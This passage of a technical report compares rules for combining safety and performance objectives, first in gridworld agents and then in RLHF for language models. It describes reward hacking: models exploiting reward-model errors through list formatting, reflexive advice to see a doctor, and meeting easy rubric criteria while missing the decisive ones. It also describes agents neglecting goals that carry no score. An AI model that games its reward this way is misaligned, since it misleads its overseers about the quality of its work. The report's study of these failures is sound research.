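The middle step is more informative. Carrying two bottles has a predicted impact of about −0.27, which rounds to zero, so the agent no longer detects the risk. An open door has an impact of −1, which rounding does not change, and SFELLA's score in Doors did not fall. This suggests that an agent needs to detect small risks, which a well-placed threshold also allows. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their steps, unlike the threshold, had not been tuned to the tasks.

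In their preprint, Smith and colleagues also tested applying the curve to each reward as it arrived instead of to the predicted totals. SFELLA then lost its lead in Breakable Bottles and did much worse than the thresholded agent in Doors. They attribute the change to different speeds of learning and say that both versions approach the same values in the end. The claim about the values can't be right in general, because adding up transformed rewards is not the same as transforming their total. Closing a door takes a step, which subtracts 1.72 on SFELLA's curve, and regains a unit of impact, which adds only 0.69. The best policy under this version is therefore to leave the door open, and further learning would not change that.

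### Food, drink and gold

The last experiment compared SFELLA with MORE, an exponential rule with a ceiling on gains. An agent moved between a food tile and a drink tile, and visiting either used up some of the other resource. Over the last 5,000 of 20,000 steps, the SFELLA and MORE agents divided their time almost identically. The SFELLA agent gained 0.98 units of food and the MORE agent gained 0.55, while both gained about the same amount of drink. The agent using the plain sum settled on a single resource to avoid the loss from crossing between tiles.

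Smith and colleagues then added a gold tile. When a visit yielded 0.1 gold, both agents spent only about four of the last 5,000 steps there. At 1.6 per visit, SFELLA spent 258.4 steps on gold and MORE spent 40, which gives 413.4 units for SFELLA and 64 for MORE. Smith and colleagues report 413.4 as SFELLA's lead over MORE, but on these visit counts it is SFELLA's total, and the lead is about 349. Their corresponding figure for a yield of 0.2 is 26.6.

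To get this gold, SFELLA let food and drink fall to an average of about −2 per 1,000 steps. Smith and colleagues consider this a small sacrifice, but that is true only if the goods are interchangeable. A creature that has to eat would die from a steady deficit however much gold it collected. The agent's record of past rewards also fades by 1% per step, so it gradually loses track of old shortfalls. A threshold on accumulated food would have ruled out such a deficit. A designer who wants SFELLA's responsiveness to large gains should therefore consider carefully which goals it may sacrifice to get them.

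### A price or a blind spot

A smooth rule that gives the task any weight will accept a small enough harm to safety in exchange for a large enough gain. If gains have no ceiling, as under SFELLA, a large enough gain can outweigh any finite harm. In Sokoban, where the careful route earns 40, an agent with accurate predictions would leave the box in the corner if doing so earned more than about 228. ELA puts a ceiling on gains, so no gain can outweigh a large harm, but gains can still outweigh small harms.

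Under a threshold rule, no gain in task performance can make up for a loss of safety below the threshold, but extra safety above it adds no value. With a threshold of 5, the agent treats safety scores of 5 and 9 as equal and will give up all four points for the slightest gain on its task. Just below the threshold, it will give up any amount of task performance for the slightest gain in safety. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), an axiomatic study of ranked objectives motivated partly by AI safety, makes this extreme preference explicit.

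The ten-hour example shows both weaknesses if B is the safety goal. (These figures are again invented.)

| Situation | Threshold of 5 for B | Sum of shifted logarithms | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (15, 5) | (16, 4.7) | (22.5, 2.5) |
| A's yield rises a hundredfold | (1,500, 5) | (1,649, 4.5) | (2,990, 0.03) |
| Only four hours available | (0, 4) | (7, 1.7) | (9, 1) |

When A becomes much more productive, the threshold still protects all 5 points of B. The shifted logarithm protects nearly as much, but the square root loses almost all of B, so we can infer little about a rule's safety from its smoothness alone. When time is short, the thresholded agent abandons A to pursue a threshold it can't reach, much as the agent with two bottles stands still.

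Flattening a utility curve does not remove an agent's incentive to keep maximising (*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). A hard threshold or a homeostatic target is therefore better than a logarithmic utility for an agent that might take more resources than it needs.

Neither agent in the gridworlds could distinguish a small, certain harm from a large, unlikely one when their predicted averages were the same. To make that distinction, a designer has to apply the curve or threshold to each run's actual results.

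### Strict priority between groups, smooth trade-offs within them

In the discussion below the essay by Smith and colleagues, one of its authors proposed combining the two approaches. Safety goals would form one group and performance goals another. The agent would add up transformed scores within each group and give safety strict priority over performance. This would let the agent make cautious trades among its safety goals and avoid ranking dozens of goals one by one, which the author considers unwieldy.

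If $f$ is a curve such as SFELLA's, the agent calculates

$$S = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{safety}} f(s_i), \qquad P = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{performance}} f(s_j),$$

and compares options by $S$ first. Exact ties in $S$ would be rare, so in practice the designer needs a threshold $\tau$. The agent would then compare options by $\min(S, \tau)$ and use $P$ to break ties. No gain in performance could make up for a value of $S$ below $\tau$.

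However, a surplus on one safety goal could still offset harm to another. Suppose there are two safety goals and $\tau$ is −1.5. Scores of (−1, 0) give $S = -1.72$, which fails. Scores of (−1, 0.5) give $S = -1.31$, which passes, although the first goal is no better off. Capping each safety score at zero prevents this. Like the thresholded agent, the hybrid agent will also neglect its performance goals if it cannot raise $S$ to $\tau$.

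No experiment seems to have tested the full hybrid, but several studies support parts of it. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves that its algorithms converge to policies that respect a strict ranking of rewards. *LexiSafe* (2026) learns from recorded data, first to keep a safety cost within a limit and then to improve performance, so it has the two tiers but not the smooth trade-offs within them. The most similar method is Park and colleagues' max-min method with thresholds. In separate tests, it kept power, energy and emissions within their limits while raising the worst-served objective. Each test had only one limit, so none of them tested how the method trades one safety goal against another.

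### A test that could settle the question

A better experiment would keep the hidden score but also report safety violations, task performance and stalls separately. It would need at least three safety goals and three performance goals, because a test with only two goals cannot show how a rule behaves within a group. It would compare an equal-weight sum, a sum with a literal weight cap, a thresholded agent, SFELLA, a curve with a ceiling and the two-tier hybrid. It should test two versions of the capped sum, one with the same cap on every weight and one with a cap only on the performance goals, since the gridworld results suggest that these would behave very differently.

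An experiment comparing the rules should tune each one equally on one set of tasks, then test it on new tasks without further adjustment. It should raise the reward for a violation step by step, from a few points to millions, and record the reward at which each agent first commits the violation. It should also vary the size and probability of the harm, add noise to the safety measure, and include tasks in which no available action meets the threshold. A smooth rule should replace the threshold if it causes no more violations than the threshold does at any reward the deployed agent could plausibly encounter, and stalls less often.

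## Do the rules hold up in language model training?

In the gridworlds, a short program computed every reward exactly, but no such program can tell whether an answer is helpful or harmless, so developers of language models rely on estimates. A rule that balances exact scores well may do worse when training optimizes heavily for scores that contain errors.

### How several scores become one training signal

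The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model, usually a second language model, learns to predict their choices. Most reward models assume that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. This is the Bradley–Terry model. The language model then writes answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If there are several reward models, an aggregation rule first combines their scores. Developers also subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model.

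Strong training against a reward model eventually finds answers that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, tracked two such shortcuts. Models trained for helpfulness tended to format their answers as lists, and models trained for harmlessness kept telling people to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer.

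In 2022, Bai and colleagues made an early attempt to train for helpfulness and harmlessness at once, using a single reward model trained on comparisons of both. The language model learned to exploit the harmlessness part, so they increased the share of helpfulness data, which adjusts the balance indirectly. Since then, the most common approach has been to train a reward model for each goal and add the scores with fixed weights.

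### A sum that works like "and"

Wang and colleagues derive a concave transform from the goal that the trained model should write the answers the starting model would write if it were limited to good ones. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying the starting probability of each answer by the probability that the answer is good. With a KL penalty of strength 1, ideal training on a reward $u$ multiplies the starting probability by $e^u$. The two factors match, apart from a constant, when $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good.

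An answer counts as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gives

$$u = \ln \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

The effective weight of the score is the slope of this curve, $1 - \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, which is the probability that the answer would lose to the reference. This weight is 0.95 for an answer with a 5% chance of winning, 0.5 for an even match and 0.01 for an answer with a 99% chance. The curve therefore levels off towards a ceiling for good answers but stays almost straight for bad ones.

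Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Training on the raw score multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by 10, while training on the transformed score multiplies it by 1.01. Few people would notice the difference in quality between the two answers, and the reward model probably cannot measure it.

For several goals, Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores:

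$$\sum_i \ln \sigma(r_i - r_{i,\text{ref}}) = \ln \prod_i p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the answer is good on goal $i$. If the judgements are independent for any given prompt and answer, the product is the probability that the answer is good on every goal. Adding the transformed scores then amounts to a logical "and". One answer might have a 90% chance of being good on each of two goals, and another a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. The raw scores have the same total, but the products are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transform favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8.

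This is a Nash product of probabilities. It avoids the usual difficulty with that rule because probabilities share a unit and have a natural zero. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt also has no effect, since the reference score rises by the same amount. The independence assumption is less reliable. If two criteria measure the same thing, the formula squares its probability and gives it double weight, even though the true chance of passing both equals the chance of passing one.

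The reference does much of the work, as the ten-hour example shows. (These figures are again invented, and they treat the points of A and B as reward model scores.)

| Reference for A | Reference for B | Result (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (8.3, 7.2) |
| 15 | 5 | (16.4, 4.5) |
| 40 | 40 | (30, 0) |

When the references are low, both scores are on the flat part of the curve and the result is the same as with ELA. When neither objective can reach its reference, the curve is nearly straight and A gets everything. A designer who sets ambitious references for every objective can therefore end up with the plain sum by accident.

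### Tests against a tuned weighted sum

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a separate reward model for each goal. Their baseline was a weighted sum of the raw scores, for which they tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 on helpfulness and kept the best one. They counted an answer as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both goals.

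The transformed sum won more often than the raw sum at every distance from the starting model. It also won in a simpler test without training, in which the starting model wrote up to 191 answers and the rule picked one. Neither that test nor light training gives much opportunity to exploit the reward models, so Wang and colleagues credit the advantage in those cases mainly to the "and" effect. Under strong training, the raw sum's results got worse while the transformed sum kept a large lead.

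The best weight on helpfulness was 0.6 in training and 0.5 in the simpler test. A cap of 0.6 on both weights would have allowed either, so no cap on the tested weights could have closed the gap. This is fairly direct evidence that a saturating transform works better than a capped sum, but it has two weaknesses. Winning required doing well on both objectives, which is what the transform is designed to reward. The judge was also trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller reward models, so it may share some of their mistakes.

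In a separate test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference without applying the curve made no difference. Applying the curve with a reference of zero for every prompt did worse than using the raw score. A Bradley–Terry score has no fixed zero, so the same number can mean a good answer to one prompt and a bad answer to another. Wang and colleagues got their improvement by estimating a reference for each prompt from 64 of the starting model's answers to it.

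The references also replace the weights, since lowering one goal's reference makes that goal easier to satisfy and lets training focus more on the others. When the best weighted sum slightly favoured helpfulness, Wang and colleagues raised the helpfulness reference from the median to the 75th percentile. The designer still has to choose priorities, but can state them as the quality each goal should reach instead of how much of one goal to trade for another.

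### Maximin between groups of people

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use maximin for people who disagree. They begin with a proof that one pooled reward model must misrepresent minorities. Its parameters differ from those that fit a given group by at least

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \eta)}{4D},$$

where $\eta$ is the group's share of the population, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ bounds the features the reward model uses. The smaller and more unusual the group, the larger the unavoidable error.

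Their method groups people by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then retraining each reward model on its group. At every training step, it updates the language model for the group with the lowest expected reward. *MPO* (2025) obtains the same max-min objective by choosing the weights that minimise a weighted sum, as the imaginary opponent did for CVaR.

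The first experiment is close to a test of goals. GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a group in which 80% wanted positive sentiment and 20% wanted brevity. The reviews were very positive but too long with a pooled reward model, whereas the max-min method made them positive and short.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating human users in three pairs of groups. The table gives the percentage of answers on 50 test prompts that GPT-4 preferred to the untrained model's. Where the data were unbalanced, group B was the minority.

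| Pair | Max-min: A | Max-min: B | Pooled, equal groups: A | Pooled, equal groups: B | Pooled, ten to one: A | Pooled, ten to one: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 45.1 |
| 2 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 57.8 | 55.6 | 55.9 | 52.6 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

Group B gained 10 to 15 percentage points over the ten-to-one model, and group A lost nothing. Group B gained 8, 2 and 3 points over the balanced model. A win rate on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points, so those smaller gains could be due to chance.

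The method also makes two changes: it gives each group its own reward model and applies maximin to the results. On the first pair, the pooled reward model predicted the minority's choices only 42% of the time in ten-to-one data, which is below chance. Separate reward models might have fixed that even with a plain average. The experiment did not compare maximin with a weighted sum of the same separate scores, so it cannot show how much maximin added.

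### When the choice of rule made no difference

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) compared seven rules for combining the same scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged pairs of answers on a dozen principles, including factuality, toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and Williams trained a separate preference model for each principle to produce the scores. The rules were a weighted sum, the minimum, a soft-min, an average with a penalty for disagreement, the lowest third, the median and the Nash product.

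Williams tested six of them, leaving out the average with a penalty, on how well they predicted human preferences. All six did about equally well and better than a single preference model, so separating the goals helped. When Williams trained GPT-2-medium with the different rules, the differences in GPT-4-Turbo's preferences between the resulting models were "indistinguishable from noise", so the choice of aggregation rule apparently did not matter. Williams notes that Bakker and colleagues had also found little practical difference between rules in 2022, though in a significantly different setting.

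This is the strongest evidence here against working on soft rules, but it is weaker than it looks because both tests measured overall preference. A rule that helps the worst-served principle but somewhat hurts the others could easily tie on that measure, and only separate results for each principle would show the difference.

When Williams fitted the weights to human choices, sycophancy was the only principle to receive a negative weight, because the answers people preferred were more sycophantic than the ones they rejected. On such data, a rule that protects honesty against flattery loses accuracy when it works as intended. Williams notes that developers can set this weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new feedback. Doing so slightly lowers measured performance but may improve what they care about.

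Some of the principles were also strongly correlated, and when most scores rise and fall together, most rules rank answers the same way. Williams's soft-min also differs from the usual logarithmic one. It averages the scores with softmax weights, so raising the better score can lower the total, which never happens with the logarithmic version. For example, at a temperature of 1, scores of 0 and 1 give 0.27, while scores of 0 and 3 give 0.14 (calculated for this report).

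### User welfare times model welfare

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, ran a more informative comparison, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the square root of two scores multiplied together:

$$W = \sqrt{U L}.$$

$U$ stands for user welfare and $L$ for the model's welfare, but neither is a claim about experience. User welfare is 50% answer quality, 20% suitable length and 30% short reasoning. Model welfare is 40% answer quality, 20% suitable length and 40% following a required reasoning format and solving a table of payoffs correctly. One baseline was the same model trained on the same data with an equally weighted sum of $U$ and $L$.

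The questions covered difficult mathematics, writing (from a collection called Medium), ambiguous questions (Ambig-QA) and safety (WildGuard). The averages in the table are this report's own calculations.

| Questions | Sum: user | Sum: model | Sum: average | Product: user | Product: model | Product: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.292 | 0.626 | 0.459 | 0.417 | 0.611 | 0.514 |
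| Writing | 0.397 | 0.780 | 0.589 | 0.465 | 0.753 | 0.609 |
| Ambiguous | 0.618 | 0.798 | 0.708 | 0.656 | 0.816 | 0.736 |
| Safety | 0.620 | 0.804 | 0.712 | 0.622 | 0.824 | 0.723 |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise that the product gave the highest $W$. The separate columns for user and model welfare are better evidence, because a model trained on $W$ ought to score well on it. User welfare was the lower score in every row, and the product raised it every time. Model welfare fell slightly on two kinds of question and rose on the other two.

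In all four rows, training on the product gave a higher average than training on the average itself. A model that had fully maximised the average could not score lower on it than another model, so the baseline had evidently not reached its optimum. The product may be easier to learn from, or the baseline may have had an unlucky run. In either case, part of the product's advantage comes from how well training worked, and the table doesn't show how much comes from that and how much from the product rewarding balance.

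Results on other measures were mostly similar. The model trained on the product gave the better answer on both scores for 106 mathematics questions, and the model trained on the sum did so for 35. Results were mixed for the other 196. On the safety questions, the product model offered a safe alternative in response to 98.0% of harmful requests, compared with 91.5% for the sum model, but the sum model was slightly more helpful with harmless requests (97.3% against 96.6%).

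The largest reported gap is on the safety questions, where the score for answer quality was 0.98 with the product and 0.61 with the sum. This result deserves the most caution because Zhu and colleagues describe a scale on which refusing a harmful request earns 0.5 and redirecting it to a safe topic earns 1, but the instructions they print for the judge reverse these two numbers. In a study with human raters, satisfaction averaged 4.15 out of 5 for GTAlign and 3.73 for the model before reinforcement learning. The raters did not see answers from the model trained on the sum, so the study doesn't help to choose between the rules.

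The product also protects safety less than one might expect. Zhu and colleagues chose it partly because it falls to zero if either side's welfare does. But safety is only one ingredient of answer quality, which is only one of the ingredients added together to make each welfare score. A harmful answer with a quality of zero can therefore still earn 0.5 for $U$ and 0.6 for $L$ through good length, reasoning and format, which gives $W = 0.55$. A designer who wants a product to protect safety has to make safety one of the factors being multiplied.

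Although the training reward uses the product, the method instructs the model to write out payoffs for itself and the user before it answers, then pick the strategy with the largest sum.

Instructions alone are probably not a good substitute for training. In *BioBlue*, the benchmark by Pihlakas and Kuriakose described earlier, language models that understood their objectives still drifted towards a single one. Nobody had trained those models on the tasks with a soft rule, so the results don't show whether such training would prevent the drift. The benchmark would be a good way to test this, because the failures appeared late in long tasks, whereas GTAlign's results come from individual answers.

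### Checklists and vetoes

By 2026, many developers were replacing a general reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), the default way to combine the results is again a sum or average, weighted if some criteria matter more.

Crowding out takes a new form in language model training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that each criterion earns a fixed share of the reward however hard it is to satisfy, so a model can satisfy easy criteria instead of the one that matters. For example, if a medical answer earns one point each for a polite tone, clear headings, a short summary and a correct dose, an answer with the wrong dose that meets the other three criteria still scores 75%.

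*Focal Reward* (2026) reports that models satisfy the easy criteria early in training while the hard ones stay unmet, and that a fixed sum can favour an answer that is good in general but misses a decisive requirement. Its method shifts reward during training towards criteria that the model does not yet satisfy, much as a concave transform shifts effective weight. This gave a consistent but modest gain across several model sizes, improving average results by 1.38 to 2.50 points over the strongest rule with fixed aggregation.

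Not every saturating curve helps. An objective that is doing badly needs a curve that stays steep at low scores. A common variant replaces the judge's yes or no with the judge's probability that the answer meets the criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* finds that this saturates too early, because confident judgements end up near 0 or 1 and the reward becomes almost binary again. Wang and colleagues' transform, the logarithm of the probability, stays steep at low scores. At a score 5 below the reference, its slope is 0.993. The plain probability has a slope of 0.007 there, so a terrible answer gains almost nothing by becoming merely bad.

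Other designs bring back fixed limits. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary rubric reward by a set of pass-or-fail checks against known tricks:

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \prod_j s_j, \qquad s_j \in \{0, 1\}.$$

One failed check reduces the whole reward to zero, so quality elsewhere cannot make up for it. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns answers about images, a confirmed violation likewise cancels the credit for the answer and the other criteria. *CARE* cites earlier work, including Huang et al. (2025), in which similar vetoes proved effective.

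A veto is a Nash product whose factors can only be 0 or 1. It is also a threshold and has the main drawback of thresholds in training. If every answer to a prompt fails a check, all the rewards are zero and the model gets no signal about which answer came closest. A curve such as the log-sigmoid still gives higher rewards to failed answers that came closer to passing.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes an arrangement between the two. It groups the criteria into dimensions, gives credit for a dimension only if all its criteria are met, and adds up the dimensions with weights. This works like a minimum within each dimension and a sum across dimensions. In the medical example, if the dose shares a dimension with three other treatment criteria, getting it wrong loses the credit for all four. Credit on one dimension can still offset failure on another, so a safety dimension would need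 a veto or a large weight.

Grouping also keeps many minor criteria from outweighing a few important ones. If a rubric has thirteen equally weighted criteria, twelve about style and one about safety, safety makes up less than 8% of the reward. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) sorts chat criteria into five dimensions (following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, style and safety) and balances the dimensions instead of the individual criteria.

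### When the lowest score is wrong

A rule that gives the most weight to the lowest score also gives the most weight to that score's errors. Suppose an answer scores 3 above its reference on helpfulness and 3 below on harmlessness. Under the log-sigmoid sum, harmlessness has an effective weight of 0.95 and helpfulness 0.05. If the answer is harmless but the reward model scored it wrongly, 95% of the weight goes to correcting a fault that does not exist, perhaps by adding another recommendation to see a doctor. The log-sigmoid transform discourages such shortcuts only once the score is above the reference.

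Vetoes make the same problem worse. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good answers, and the errors are independent, about 40% of good answers get no reward.

A plain sum is also vulnerable to errors, particularly scores that are too high. Training favors whichever score is easiest to inflate, and one badly flawed reward model can be enough to ruin the result. Under a minimum or a product, inflating one score achieves little while another stays low, so the model would have to exploit several flaws together. But the soft rules are more vulnerable than the sum to scores that are too low.

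An inflated score can still do harm under a soft rule by hiding a neglected goal. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety rubrics for AI agents, compared model-written rubrics with a human-revised version on 200 training examples. The revised version was generally stricter, which suggests that unrevised rubrics tend to be too lenient. With a lenient safety criterion, the safety score would be high enough that even maximin would direct training toward another goal.

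Designers can limit the damage from an error in one score. The log-sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1, so an error of one point in a score changes the total by at most one point, whereas a plain logarithm or an exponential penalty can magnify it many times. Averaging the lowest few scores dilutes a single error further. Using several reward models for the same goal also helps. When they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, and Williams cites work by Coste and colleagues in which penalising such disagreement worked well. Disagreement between reward models for different goals need not be an error, because an answer can be both helpful and harmful. None of the training experiments above deliberately introduced an error into one score to test which rule limited the damage best.

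### Goals missing from the list

No aggregation rule can protect a goal that has no score. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, goals left out of the objective end at their lowest possible level. The theorem also covers the log-sigmoid sum, because its curve flattens but never stops rising.

One of GTAlign's baselines is a small example. It was trained only on user welfare, which gives no credit for the required reasoning format. Before reinforcement learning, the model's format score was above 0.4 on all four kinds of question. Afterwards, it was at most 0.2 on each and below 0.08 on two. Leaving out the format doesn't reduce this reward and probably saves tokens, which increases it.

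Some rules, such as clipping, fall outside the theorem. A clipped score stops rising at its ceiling, so once a model has reached every ceiling, sacrificing an unlisted goal further doesn't raise its score. Protecting that goal doesn't raise the score either, and the model may already have damaged it before reaching the ceilings.

The KL penalty helps more because it applies to every change in the model's answers, including changes in qualities that nobody listed. Training then stops at a compromise between reward and distance from the starting model, far from the extremes in the theorem. Wang and colleagues needed a weaker penalty to move a model the same distance with their saturating reward, because moving further gains little once a score has saturated. At the same penalty, a saturating rule should therefore disturb unlisted qualities less than a raw sum does. This protection is only as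 good as the starting model, and it weakens whenever developers relax the penalty to get more out of training.

### Changing only the rule

A decisive experiment would change only the rule. Every run would use the same starting model, prompts, reward models and normalisation, because normalising rewards separately can change the outcome by itself. The rules should include a tuned weighted sum, the same sum with a cap, the log-sigmoid sum, the Nash product, a logarithmic soft-min, the average of the lowest third and a veto. Each rule would get the same amount of tuning and several runs with different random seeds. The researchers would compare the models at equal distances from the starting model, including distances large enough for the plain weighted sum to start failing.

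The test needs goals that conflict, unlike many of Williams's principles, and people should rate the answers on each goal separately. The researchers would lower one reward model's scores for a recognisable class of harmless answers and raise another's for a class of bad ones, then measure how much these errors affect the results under each rule. They would also leave one goal out of the combined objective and record how the answers score on it. A soft rule is worth its extra complexity if it produces clearly better results on the worst-served goal than the best capped sum does, both with and without the planted errors. If a tuned sum does as well, developers should prefer the sum.
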